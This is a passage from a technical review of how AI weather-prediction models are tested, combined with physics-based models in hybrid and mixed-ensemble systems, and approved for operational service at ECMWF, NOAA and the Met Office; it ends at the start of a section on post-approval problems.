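Physics-based models have equations for mass and moisture, so any imbalance comes from numerical approximation, and developers can compute every term. Learned models often output too few variables for developers to do the same. According to *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026), GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather all predict pressure reduced to sea level, and only GraphCast predicts precipitation. None of the three predicts evaporation. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the pressure at the actual surface from the terrain height and take evaporation from another source, and the errors in those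 estimates may be larger than the imbalance in the model. Comparing the estimated total mass at the start with the total on day 10 is still useful, because a steady drift would show up even if the estimate is slightly wrong.

Some developers now constrain learned models to conserve global mass and energy. This can correct the global total while leaving local errors in place. For example, if a model creates too much water over the Indian Ocean, removing the excess evenly across the globe corrects the total but makes the rest of the world too dry.

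The global total of kinetic energy should not drift steadily during a forecast, even though kinetic energy is not conserved. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports that most models trained on squared error lost kinetic energy as the forecast progressed, while FourCastNet 3, which its developers trained on CRPS, gained it.

### Response to idealised disturbances

Evaluators can also change the starting state in ways whose effects are known from theory. For example, they can lower the pressure in one region without changing the wind. In a physics-based model, waves then spread from the region, and within hours the wind adjusts towards balance with the new pressure field. Another test is to remove the moisture from a young hurricane, which should then fail to develop. Such artificial states do not occur in the training data, so a network that had only memorised typical sequences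 of weather maps would be unlikely to respond correctly.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather in four classical experiments with local disturbances. They concluded that it encodes realistic physics in those cases, and they suggested using such models to test hypotheses before running computationally intensive physics-based simulations. This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than a catalogue of past weather, but it responds quite differently from a physics-based model when the disturbance is very small.

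### The butterfly effect test

A tiny change in the atmosphere grows fastest where thunderstorms release heat. Within 6 to 12 hours it can completely change where individual clouds form. Waves and outflow from the storms spread the difference, which grows until even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. The smaller the initial change, the faster it grows at first, so improving the starting state brings smaller and smaller gains. Researchers in the field call this limit on forecasting the butterfly effect. In simpler chaotic systems, small differences grow at the same rate whatever their size, so a sufficiently accurate starting state could extend the forecast indefinitely.

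To test a model, researchers start several forecasts from nearly identical states and measure how quickly the winds diverge. They then repeat the test with smaller differences. The usual measure is difference kinetic energy:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is taken across the forecasts. Making the initial differences ten times smaller reduces DKE by a factor of 100.

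Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather and ICON from 26 June 2021, a date with strong thunderstorms over North America. They disturbed the starting conditions using ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in the analysis, first at full size and then at 0.1 percent of that size. With the full-size disturbances, Pangu-Weather's difference kinetic energy (DKE) after three days was about half of ICON's and had a broadly similar pattern. With the smaller disturbances, Pangu-Weather's DKE grew only about threefold in three days and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's.

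In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned or hybrid models. They also ran some of them on ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as on the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run neural networks:

| Model | Fast early growth | Effect of switching to a CPU | Forecast limit implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, 20 km grid | Yes | — | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather | No | None | No limit |
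| Aurora | No | Not tested | No limit |
| FourCastNet 2 | Weak | Fast growth disappeared | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM | Yes | Fast growth disappeared | About 17 days |
| GraphCast | Yes | Spread fell by a factor of about 5 | About 15 days |
| GenCast | Weak | Not tested | Unclear |

The fast growth in the learned models came from numerical noise. GPUs often calculate with reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the disturbances under test. An evaluator can detect this noise by running a model several times from the same starting state on the same hardware, since any spread between those runs is an artefact. In ICON, the differences first grew near rain and at small scales, driven mainly by air spreading out from storms. No learned model reproduced this combination, so measuring the growth rate alone would have made GraphCast look far more realistic than it was.

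The missing limit matters for research on predictability. At Pangu-Weather's error growth rate in the 2023 test, every tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting state would extend the forecast by about two days. Anyone who used the model to estimate the value of better observations would therefore overstate the long-term gain.

### Predicting the past

In their August 2026 preprint, Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause of this behaviour partly by training networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. They used the same design and ERA5 data as an ordinary forecast model, but swapped the input and the target output. The forecasts stayed skilful (anomaly correlation above 0.6) for 9.1 days and the "backcasts" for 6.5 days.

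That the backcasts worked at all is surprising, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. The researchers illustrate the problem with the equation for heat spreading along a bar. A temperature ripple with wavenumber k, which is larger for shorter ripples, changes over time t as

T(k, t) = T(k, 0) · exp(−κk²t)

where κ measures how fast heat spreads. Suppose a ripple fades to 1 percent of its size in an hour. Running the equation backwards for an hour multiplies any error in that ripple by 100. For a ripple half as long, it multiplies the error by 100 million. Physics-based simulations blow up for this reason when run backwards.

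The researchers again attribute this to the fast, small-scale motions missing from the training data. The networks learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without having to reproduce the motions themselves, so the rapid error growth that would make backcasts fail is mostly absent.

The test used Lorenz 96, a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow variables at long time steps made accurate forecasts and skilful backcasts, and tiny disturbances grew slowly in them. Networks that learned from all the variables at the shortest time step had forecast errors about seven times larger, their backcasts blew up, and tiny disturbances grew quickly. All the networks had the same design and were trained on squared error, so smoothing cannot be the main cause of the difference.

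Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its 24-hour network stays skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 for its 1-hour network, but small disturbances grow slowly in it. In the 1-hour network they grow almost as they do in ICON, starting at small scales and extending to larger ones. However, the fastest growth was not always near rain, and at the smallest scales the spread became larger than is physically possible. The 1-hour network also behaved unphysically near the poles, so the researchers excluded those regions from the main comparison. They call the growth "butterfly-like" but do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

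Selz and Craig suggest a different problem with the training data. Every analysis contains errors about 1,000 times larger than the disturbances in their test. Training on such data would tend to make a network give almost the same forecast for two almost identical starting states. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found the butterfly effect missing from networks trained on output from the climate model PlaSim, which contains no analysis errors. This favours their own explanation, although analysis errors could still contribute in models trained on ERA5.

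### What this means for ensembles

An ensemble made by adding tiny random disturbances to the starting state of a deterministic learned model takes little computing, but its members would stay too close together, and a forecaster could mistake their agreement for certainty. The disturbances need to be as large as the real uncertainty in the analysis, and even that may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite a test of Pangu-Weather with three kinds of disturbance, including some derived from the IFS, in which every version underestimated the uncertainty.

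The missing butterfly effect probably matters little for most forecasts when disturbances are of realistic size. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect becomes dominant only when starting errors fall to about 10 percent of their present size. They name two possible exceptions, large outbreaks of thunderstorms over continents and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms. In both, small-scale errors may grow into large-scale ones unusually fast, so spread should be checked against error separately in these cases.

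Ensembles such as GenCast and AIFS create their spread with random noise inside the model, so they do not depend on the growth of tiny disturbances. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models also reproduce fast early growth poorly. At wavelengths of about 400 km, however, the members of AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 already differed as much as they could at the first forecast step, so there was no further growth to measure. Only NeuralGCM started with a much smaller spread at that scale, and its spread did not catch up.

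### Tracing a forecast to its causes

When a learned model predicts an unexpected storm, a forecaster may want to know which part of the starting state produced it. Software can calculate the gradient of the forecast, which is how much a chosen result changes for a small change in each starting value. If the gradient of a city's rainfall with respect to the temperature at a distant point is 0.5 mm per degree, warming that point by 0.1 degrees in the starting state adds 0.05 mm to the city's forecast rainfall.

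Gradients showed that distant locations influenced GraphCast's and AIFS's rain forecasts for the Dubai storm of April 2024. Selz and Craig cite a similar analysis of the European cyclone Xynthia to support their view that most learned models reproduce the large-scale disturbances that grow fastest.

Gradients can also guide a search for a better starting state. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this for two GraphCast forecasts a day throughout 2020 and reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. They had previously used the method to estimate how far ahead the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave could have been predicted. The search requires data on the weather that followed, so forecasters cannot use it in real time. It is also unclear how much of the adjustment corrects real errors in the analysis and how much compensates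 for errors in GraphCast. Running the adjusted states in a physics-based model would help separate the two.

Vonich and Hakim argue that their results challenge the two-week limit on forecasts. GraphCast provides doubtful evidence on that question because it lacks a realistic butterfly effect. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable for studying it.

These explanations have had limited validation. A gradient accurately describes how the network responds to a very small change, but both the network and the atmosphere may respond differently to a large one. The fine-tuning experiment for Dubai supports the idea that GraphCast uses what it learns in other regions, but it does not confirm that the gradient map identifies the real causes of the storm. Hakim and Agrawal checked their altered Hurricane Fiona only in other versions of NeuralGCM, which can share the same error.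 A stronger test would make the change that the gradient indicates in an independent physics-based model and compare its response with the network's.

Beylich and colleagues instead examine how a network builds up its forecast. GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather each pass weather data through 16 to 48 successive blocks, and normally only the last block's output becomes a map. The researchers trained a simple conversion for each intermediate output so that the model's own final step could turn that output into winds, pressures and temperatures. In all three models, the early blocks mainly changed large weather patterns and later ones added finer detail. Winds and pressures were in balance at large scales throughout and came into balance gradually at smaller scales.

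This shows the stage at which a physical inconsistency appears or disappears, which could help developers correct it. But the conversions are trained to approximate the model's final internal state, so some of the skill in the intermediate maps may come from the conversions. The method also does not identify which observation or feature of the starting state caused a storm to deepen in one run when it had stayed weak in the previous run.

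## Combining physics-based and learned models

A weather service does not have to choose between a physics-based model and a learned one. It can combine them, and the point where the two join determines what the combination can gain and how it tends to fail. Meteorologists call many such systems "hybrid", a word that Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, find too vague. Four arrangements cover most of what services now run or test:

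- **Post-processing:** the physics-based model runs alone, and a statistical or learned method corrects its output.
- **Learned processes inside a physics solver:** a neural network and the solver exchange information at every time step, as in NeuralGCM.
- **Spectral nudging:** a learned model runs first, and its forecast then steers the large-scale flow of a physics-based model.
- **Mixed ensembles:** a service pools the members of a physics-based ensemble and a learned one after both have finished.

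Forecast scores don't measure the work and hardware needed to run both physics-based and learned models. Shipway and colleagues at the Met Office warn that running both may double the work of development and maintenance. Neural networks also run best on graphics processors, while most physics-based models still use ordinary processors.

### Correcting the output with past errors

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), the correction that Wessel and colleagues applied to the IFS ensemble, replaces the members with a normal distribution for the temperature Y at one grid cell and lead time:

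Y ~ N(μ, σ²)

μ = a + b m + c₁ sin(2πd/365.25) + c₂ cos(2πd/365.25)

σ² = γ + δ s²

Here m is the mean of the members, s² is their variance and d is the day of the year. The coefficients a and b correct the mean, c₁ and c₂ let the correction change with the season, and γ and δ adjust the spread. The researchers fitted the coefficients by regressing the actual temperatures of 2018 and 2019 on m and the seasonal terms, then regressing the squares of the remaining errors on s². Two years of daily forecasts give about 730 cases for fitting the six coefficients.

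Suppose the members average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the fit gives a = 1.5, b = 0.95, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, with no seasonal term. The corrected forecast has a mean of 20.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. The probability of a temperature above 22 °C rises from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

The IFS ensemble needed this kind of widening because its spread-skill ratio for land temperature was only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times. EMOS brought the ratio close to 1. It also lowered CRPS by 14 percent at 72 hours, compared with 25 percent for WeatherNext 2, so a few regressions per grid cell achieved more than half of the learned model's improvement.

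EMOS takes very little computing, but it needs an archive of forecasts from a model similar to the current one. ECMWF upgraded the IFS between 2019 and 2022, so some of the coefficients may have corrected errors that the 2022 version no longer made.

EMOS can only correct recurring errors. If every member misses a storm, adjusting the mean and variance will not put the storm in the forecast. The normal distribution can also have the wrong shape far from the mean, which probably explains why EMOS forecast too many heat records. Over Africa, it improved the Brier score for extreme heat by only 2 to 3 percent. Because EMOS treats each grid cell separately, it does not produce coherent maps. Services usually then arrange the corrected values in the same order as the raw members, so that a member that was warm in one town is also warm in the next.

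### Learned processes inside a physics solver

A neural network can supply P_q, the term in the earlier moisture equation that covers clouds too small for the grid, while the solver still computes transport by the wind. The network receives the current state at each step, and its output changes the state it receives at the next.

Developers can train such a network separately to imitate an existing cloud or radiation scheme. This may save computing time, but the network will copy the scheme's errors. It may also perform well on single steps but drift once it is part of the model, because its small errors lead to states unlike those it trained on. NeuralGCM's developers avoided this by training the network inside the solver, so the training accounts for how each correction affects the later forecast. Their network can also compensate for errors caused by the solver's coarse grid. This approach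 requires a solver through which software can calculate gradients, which most operational models do not have.

NeuralGCM had mixed results in the energy tests described earlier, and it does not yet provide everything forecasters need. Wessel and colleagues had to leave it out of their main comparison because its forecasts do not include temperature at 2 m above the ground and were available only on a 1.5° grid. At the equator, one cell of that grid covers about as much area as 350 IFS columns. NeuralGCM is also not operational, and the available forecasts start from ERA5.

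### Steering the large-scale flow

Spectral nudging relies on learned models for large weather patterns, which they often predict better than physics-based models, and leaves the detail to physics. Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, developed it for real-time global forecasts at Canada's weather service. They ran GraphCast first, then ran the Canadian physics-based model, GEM, with one extra operation in each time step:

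F_new = F + (β Δt/τ) [F_L − F]_large

F is a GEM field such as temperature, and F_L is the same field in the learned forecast. The subscript "large" means that the program splits the difference into waves of different lengths and keeps only the long ones. The time step Δt is 450 seconds, τ is 12 hours, and β sets the strength at each height. At full strength, each step removes about 1 percent of the large-scale difference. If nothing else changed, 37 percent of it would remain after 12 hours. GEM can therefore still depart from GraphCast if the effect of its own physics is strong enough.

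The researchers used what they knew of GraphCast's weaknesses to decide what to steer:

- They kept waves longer than 2,750 km and removed those shorter than 2,250 km, because after three to five days GraphCast has too little variability at scales below about 2,500 km.
- They steered wind and temperature but not humidity, which added computing cost and had a harmful effect on cyclone intensity.
- They left the stratosphere free because GraphCast is less accurate there.
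- They left the air near the ground free because GraphCast has too few levels there.

Before building the hybrid, the researchers checked how much of GraphCast's advantage over the physics-based model GEM came from its smoother forecasts. They compared both models' forecasts with weather-balloon measurements, then removed the small-scale detail from both forecasts and repeated the comparison. In the first three days, GraphCast's advantage in the middle of the atmosphere shrank considerably, which means that much of it had come from smoothing. By day 5, the advantage was nearly the same with or without the small-scale detail. A hybrid can benefit only from the part of the advantage that isn't due to smoothing, so it should help mainly after day 3.

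The hybrid gained up to 34 hours of predictive skill over GEM alone. But *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* (Separovic, Husain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the operational version's developers, reports negligible improvement in the first 72 hours and fairly small gains near the surface at all lead times.

In May 2026, Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced that the hybrid, which it had scheduled to replace its physics-only global forecast, was operational. The hybrid now uses GEML, a learned model that the agency built on GraphCast's code and fine-tuned on Canadian analyses. The agency kept the physics-based model because current learned models predict too few variables for operational needs and smooth out fine detail.

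Separovic and colleagues trace the weak short-range result to training on squared error. At each wavelength, that error is proportional to

(1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ)

where Γ is the amplitude of the forecast waves relative to the real ones, and ρ is the correlation between the two. The expression is smallest when Γ = ρ. If the correlation at some wavelength is only 0.5, halving the amplitude of the waves lowers the expression from 1.00 to 0.75. The team replaced the second part with 2 max(Γ², 1)(1 − ρ), which removes the reward for weakening waves.

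This change let them steer smaller waves, humidity and air closer to the ground. On days 2 to 5, the new hybrid had 5 to 15 percent less error than the physics-only system in the northern middle and high latitudes. It was also better than the standard hybrid at short range, but had up to 10 percent more error beyond day 3 in winter and day 6 in summer. The team is therefore exploring it for short-range forecasts and plans to extend steering to its kilometre-scale regional models in 2027.

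### ECMWF's version

Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, steered the IFS with a version of AIFS that predicts temperature and wind on all 137 IFS levels instead of the usual 13, so they could also steer the air near the ground. This version has a coarse grid of about 120 km, which is enough because they steered only waves longer than 2,000 km. They tested daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, after AIFS's training data ends.

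The hybrid gained up to 1.5 days of skill in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere. It also had fewer forecast busts, which the researchers define as six-day forecasts of the pressure pattern with an anomaly correlation below 40 percent. The counts are small, but they fell in all three regions: from 6 to 3 over Europe, from 14 to 9 over North America and from 12 to 5 over East Asia.

Cyclone track forecasts gained about 12 hours of lead time, while intensity forecasts changed little. Forecasts of heavy summer rain improved by up to 5 percent in hills and mountains. Winter forecasts got slightly worse, though this could be due to chance.

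Steering increased the computation needed to run the IFS by about 13 percent. Most of the extra computation goes to finding the tropopause, the upper limit of the steering, at every place and time step. A fixed upper limit would cut the increase to 2.5 percent but lose much of the benefit in the tropics.

The learned model in a hybrid also needs to be retrained. When the researchers fine-tuned AIFS on analyses for 2016–2020 instead of 2016–2023, some scores were up to 10 percent worse, though still better than those of the IFS alone. They could not separate the benefit of more data from that of newer data.

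Steering can also hide mistakes in the physics. The researchers doubled the rate at which thunderstorm updraughts mix with surrounding air, a change known to harm large-scale forecasts. In the hybrid, the damage to winds and temperatures aloft appeared about half as large as it did without steering. A developer who tested new physics only in the hybrid could approve a harmful change, so each change also needs a test without steering.

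### AIFS beside the IFS

AIFS has one version for single forecasts, trained on squared error, and one for ensembles, trained on CRPS. Both use a grid spacing of about 28 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS. A graph network compresses the weather fields into a coarser internal state, a transformer moves that state forward in time, and another network converts it back.

Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, compared the AIFS and IFS ensembles with a hybrid of the two. They steered each of 50 IFS members towards an AIFS member with the same starting state. A single AIFS forecast as the target for all of them would have pulled the members together and made the ensemble overconfident. The comparison covers 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026:

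| Quantity | IFS | Hybrid | AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and temperature aloft | Least accurate | Up to 2 days' gain in the tropics, about half a day elsewhere | Similar to the hybrid, better for tropical temperature |
| 10 m wind at stations | Close to the hybrid | Most accurate | Clearly the least accurate |
| 2 m temperature at stations | Least accurate | Slightly better than IFS | Clearly the most accurate |
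| Cyclone position | Largest error | About 12–24 hours' gain | About 12–36 hours' gain |
| Cyclone peak wind | 10–15 knots too weak | About the same as IFS | 23–30 knots too weak |

The surface rows are for the Northern Hemisphere. For surface weather, the hybrid's improvement over the IFS depends heavily on what the forecasts are compared with. It reached 15 percent against ECMWF's analysis but was typically only 1 to 3 percent against weather station observations. Part of the difference may come from the oceans, where there are few stations. A service whose users live on land should expect an improvement closer to the station figure.

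The hybrid also made some forecasts worse. Forecasts of near-ground humidity at tropical stations were about 2 percent worse in the first six days, and forecasts of temperatures aloft in the tropics were worse after day 12 in winter. AIFS had too much spread in the first days.

Steering increased the computation needed for the IFS ensemble by about 9 percent, not counting the computation for the AIFS forecasts. The coarse version of AIFS produces each member's 15-day forecast in under a minute on one A100 graphics processor. This timing does not apply to the operational version because its grid is finer.

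ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index, which is used for warnings, compares today's forecast with the same model's forecasts for past dates. AIFS was trained on those dates, so a hybrid's forecasts for them could be more accurate than its forecasts of new weather. The researchers therefore compared the hybrid with past forecasts from the IFS alone. They report better scores for the index, even though the forecasts being compared come from different systems.

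### When an average beats the better forecast

A simpler option is to run both models and average their forecasts. If neither has an average bias, their error standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ, the average has an error of

σ_avg = ½ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the two models have errors of 2.0 K and 1.8 K. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the average of the two forecasts has an error of 1.70 K, lower than either model's. If the correlation is 0.95, the average has an error of 1.88 K, so a forecaster would do better to use the second model alone. Averaging improves on the second model only when the correlation is below about 0.79.

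Unequal weights help somewhat. At a correlation of 0.6, the best weights are 37 percent for the weaker model and 63 percent for the stronger one, and they lower the error to 1.69 K. When the correlation exceeds the ratio of the two errors, which is 0.9 here, the formula gives the weaker model a negative weight. Such weights are very sensitive to small errors in the estimated correlation, so leaving that model out is safer.

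Evaluators can estimate ρ from past forecasts, but errors in the reference will raise the estimate. Suppose two models have independent errors of 1 K, and the evaluator scores both against an analysis that is wrong by 0.5 K. The analysis error is then counted in both forecasts' errors, and the measured correlation is 0.2 instead of zero. If two models start from the same analysis, their forecasts also share its errors, and the resulting correlation is real.

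A mixed ensemble keeps all the members instead of averaging them, so a deep storm in one model stays deep. For two large ensembles with equal weight,

CRPS_pool = ½ (CRPS₁ + CRPS₂) − ¼ ∫ [F₁(z) − F₂(z)]² dz

F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that the two ensembles assign to a value no higher than z. If the ensembles always agree, the last term is zero and pooling gains nothing. The pool's score is never worse than the average of the two ensembles' scores, but it can be worse than the better one. If the ensembles have a CRPS of 1.0 K and 0.9 K, the last term has to exceed 0.05 K for the pool to score better than the second ensemble.

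Disagreement between ensembles helps only when it reflects real uncertainty. If one ensemble runs 2 K warmer than the other because of a lasting bias, pooling them adds 1 K² to the variance every day, even when the weather is easy to predict. Each ensemble therefore needs its own bias correction before pooling.

### NOAA's mixed ensemble

NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, put three new systems into service on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). Two are purely learned and one is mixed:

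| System | Type | Members | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | Learned, single forecast | 1 | About 0.3% of the GFS |
| AIGEFS | Learned ensemble | 31 | About 9% of the physics-based ensemble, GEFS |
| HGEFS | AIGEFS and GEFS pooled | 62 | Needs both ensembles |

AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA fine-tuned to start from NOAA's own analyses. NOAA's *Change Log* reports that it forecasts large-scale patterns and hurricane tracks significantly better than the GFS does. NOAA made two changes specifically to improve its forecasts of hurricane intensity. One was a loss function that, like the Canadian one, treats wavelengths separately so that training favors smooth forecasts less.

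The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *NOAA Deploys AI Weather Models, Including First Hybrid Ensemble* that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes to run. GraphCast's developers reported a minute or less for a ten-day forecast. AIGFS may take much longer because an operational run also prepares input and writes out products. The computing figure probably covers only the forecast itself, but AIGFS also depends on NOAA's data assimilation, which runs a physics-based model around the clock.

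Accounts of AIGEFS's skill differ. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes it as comparable to that of GEFS, whereas insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) cites early results showing that AIGEFS extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours. Both could be true if the gain applies only to certain variables or regions, and anyone choosing between the two ensembles would need to know which ones.

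According to Particle.news, initial tests show HGEFS consistently outperforming both of the ensembles it combines. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, since a physics-based ensemble and a learned one should differ more than two versions of the same model. Some of the improvement may come from ensemble size alone. For a well-calibrated ensemble, going from 31 to 62 members lowers the ordinary CRPS by about 1.6 percent, even if the new members come from the same model. A fair test would use scores that remove this effect, or compare HGEFS with 62 members of AIGEFS.

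NOAA calls HGEFS the first system of its kind in operation, and Canada's weather service says the same about its own hybrid. Both claims can be correct because NOAA combines finished forecasts, while Canada's service uses one model to steer another.

### Whether services still need physics-based forecasts

Nearly every learned system in operation depends on physics-based models for starting conditions and training data, and this is the most common argument for keeping those models. But data assimilation and reanalysis, which supply the conditions and data, need only short physics-based forecasts, not 50 members that run for 15 days. A weather service could keep its assimilation system and leave the long forecasts to a learned ensemble.

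The long forecasts need a different justification, and the best one available is that their errors differ from those of learned models. HGEFS's lead over both of its parts supports this. So does the finding by Zhang and colleagues that GraphCast and FuXi tend to make errors on the same record-breaking events, since a second learned model may then add little. But the ECMWF experiment with single forecasts is evidence against it. The hybrid and the operational AIFS had similar numbers of busts, though not always on the same dates, and Polichtchouk and colleagues attribute the different dates to differences between the two versions of AIFS. Combining learned models may therefore provide some of the same variety in errors. Any service with an archive of both kinds of forecast can measure how correlated their errors are in its own region, and should do so separately for ordinary days and for large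 errors.

Purely learned ensembles are the strongest evidence against long physics-based forecasts. WeatherNext 2 predicted temperature better than the IFS ensemble, even after the IFS forecasts were corrected with EMOS. In ECMWF's own comparison, the AIFS ensemble matched the hybrid above the surface and did better on cyclone tracks and surface temperature. Adding physics clearly helped only with wind, heavy rain and cyclone strength.

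Much of that benefit may come from resolution. Polichtchouk and colleagues link AIFS's poor surface winds to its 28 km grid, and a coarser version of AIFS did considerably worse. A learned model on a 9 km grid might close the gap, but it would need training data at that resolution, which comes from physics-based models. Shipway and colleagues estimate that halving the grid spacing of a physics-based model takes about eight times the computing power.

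Physics-based models such as the IFS and GEM produce cloud, precipitation type and many other fields that customers already use, and a hybrid continues to supply them all. This is another practical reason to keep the physics-based component, but it is getting weaker as learned models add such fields. Aurora 1.5, for example, added 22 surface variables.

Models that start directly from observations would remove the need for physics-based assimilation. So far, ObsCast has shown competitive results only at short range over a limited area, while the more ambitious global claims for FuXiWeather2 come from its developers. Shipway and colleagues also warn that a model that depends only on observations is vulnerable when a satellite fails, a sensor's calibration changes or a new instrument replaces an old one, a risk that accuracy scores from normal periods will not show. In a conventional system,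 the short physics-based forecast fills the gap. Evaluators can test this vulnerability by withholding one satellite's data for a few weeks of past forecasts and measuring how much accuracy each system loses.

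## Approving a learned model for service and monitoring it

ECMWF and NOAA have both put learned models into service, while the Met Office is still trialling its model, FastNet. The steps are broadly the same everywhere: tests on past dates, a live trial beside the existing system, scorecards, a review by forecasters, approval with known faults listed, and then monitoring, with the option of returning to the old system. The services differ in how long they spend on each step and how much they publish.

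### Past dates first, then live runs

| Model | Test on past dates | Live runs before service | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, single forecast (ECMWF) | 2023 | About 16 months | 25 February 2025 |
| AIFS version 2 (ECMWF) | January–March 2026 | 4 weeks of test data for users | 12 May 2026 |
| AIGFS (NOAA) | 2023, two forecasts a day | About 20 months of experimental runs | 17 December 2025 |
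| FastNet (Met Office) | 2022 | Still running | Not in service |

A test on past dates can cover every season in a few days of computing. A live trial takes much longer, but it includes late data and failed jobs, and the weather can't have been in the training data.

AIFS had a 16-month live trial. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ran four times a day from October 2023, with public forecasts. But ECMWF approved a new version, the first to predict soil moisture, so most of the trial forecasts gave no evidence of how soil moisture would affect the rest of the output. The first serious fault after launch came from soil moisture.

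In *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (2025), Tabas, Wang and colleagues at NOAA compared the physics-based GFS with a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on NOAA's analyses, using 730 forecasts from 2023. The fine-tuned model had about 10 percent less error than the GFS in the 500 hPa pressure pattern at ten days. Its errors were larger than the GFS's for most variables in the first two days, and for temperature near the ground in the first four to five days. The researchers suspect that two years of NOAA analyses were too little for the network to adapt to its new starting data. They began real-time runs in April 2024 but put only one month of them, from 11 September to 11 October, through NOAA's own verification system, and a month in autumn cannot reveal a fault that appears only over snow.

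FastNet has passed the first step. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that it beat the Met Office's physics-based global model on a range of scores for 2022, a year held back from training. The Met Office publishes an illustration of FastNet's output every day, which its page *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes as a non-operational trial for research only. No purely AI model contributes to the Met Office's operational output, according to its article *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*.

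Upgrades get shorter trials. Users had 82 days to test data from ECMWF's 2026 upgrade of the IFS, but only 28 days for the AIFS version that went live with it. They mainly checked that the new files arrived and that their software could read them. ECMWF asked users to mark their data feeds as ready but also switched over those who did not, so users could not use this step to block the upgrade over forecast quality.

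### Reading the scorecards

A scorecard is a grid of coloured cells, each showing whether the new system beat the old one for one variable, region, lead time and score. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for AIFS version 2 covers 11 regions and ten lead times, so each variable has 110 cells per score. If the two versions were equally good, five or six of those cells would still look significant at the 95 percent level by chance. These false results tend to cluster because neighbouring lead times share the same weather, so a coloured patch from one winter needs confirmation in another season.

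*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the two scorecards ECMWF published for this upgrade. The first compares the new AIFS, started from the new IFS analysis, with the old AIFS started from the old analysis, which is the change users would notice. Most cells for the first five days improved, but temperature errors near the ground in the Arctic were up to 30 percent larger. The second scorecard starts both versions from the new analysis, so the old version's results show how AIFS would have performed if ECMWF had upgraded only the IFS. The new version was clearly better in this comparison, which was the relevant one for approval because the IFS upgrade was going ahead.

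The Arctic loss may have arisen because the upgraded IFS treats snow on sea ice differently and the trial analyses used for retraining included only one northern winter month, December 2024. Chantry and colleagues approved of the retrained model anyway, because the losses were smaller when measured against observations and the new version added variables and smoothed its forecasts less. They give no numerical threshold for approval. A service can keep the results from influencing its criteria by writing down beforehand which losses would block approval.

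### When forecasters see the model

NOAA has an established procedure for evaluating physics-based models. The Environmental Modeling Center's *HREFv3 OFFICIAL EVALUATION* (2020) gives the timetable for a regional ensemble. Parallel runs began on 8 April 2020, and eight weeks of formal evaluation followed in two blocks. Field offices had to send recommendations by 7 August, three weeks before staff briefed the director, and NOAA planned the launch for February 2021. The Model Evaluation Group, which ran the evaluation, works with regional offices and outside partners to review all current and proposed models.

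The same group reviewed the learned models late in their development. In October 2025, Wang, Cui and colleagues wrote in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that a more comprehensive review would follow within weeks. The models entered service on 17 December.

ECMWF did part of this work after launch. According to the ECMWF Newsletter, staff could begin studying how AIFS performed on individual events, with feedback from forecasters, only once it was running operationally beside the IFS. This order is defensible as long as the IFS remains available, but it means that the first users are also testing the model.

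### Approval with known faults

Neither service waited for a model without faults. NOAA's launch announcement, which ECO Magazine carried under the title *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, listed worse hurricane intensity forecasts as a weakness of AIGFS. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* is more detailed and changes as staff learn more. Among the entries:

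- Winds around cyclones are too weak, in the tropics and elsewhere.
- Cloud cover is too often partial when the sky should be clear or fully overcast.
- Small amounts of rain fall repeatedly over the Sahara on days when rain looks impossible.
- Errors in solar radiation are larger than the IFS's around the Horn of Africa, although AIFS is generally the better of the two for this variable.

Unlike a global score, a list like this gives forecasters limits they can act on, such as not using the wind speed near a cyclone.

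### What has gone wrong after approval

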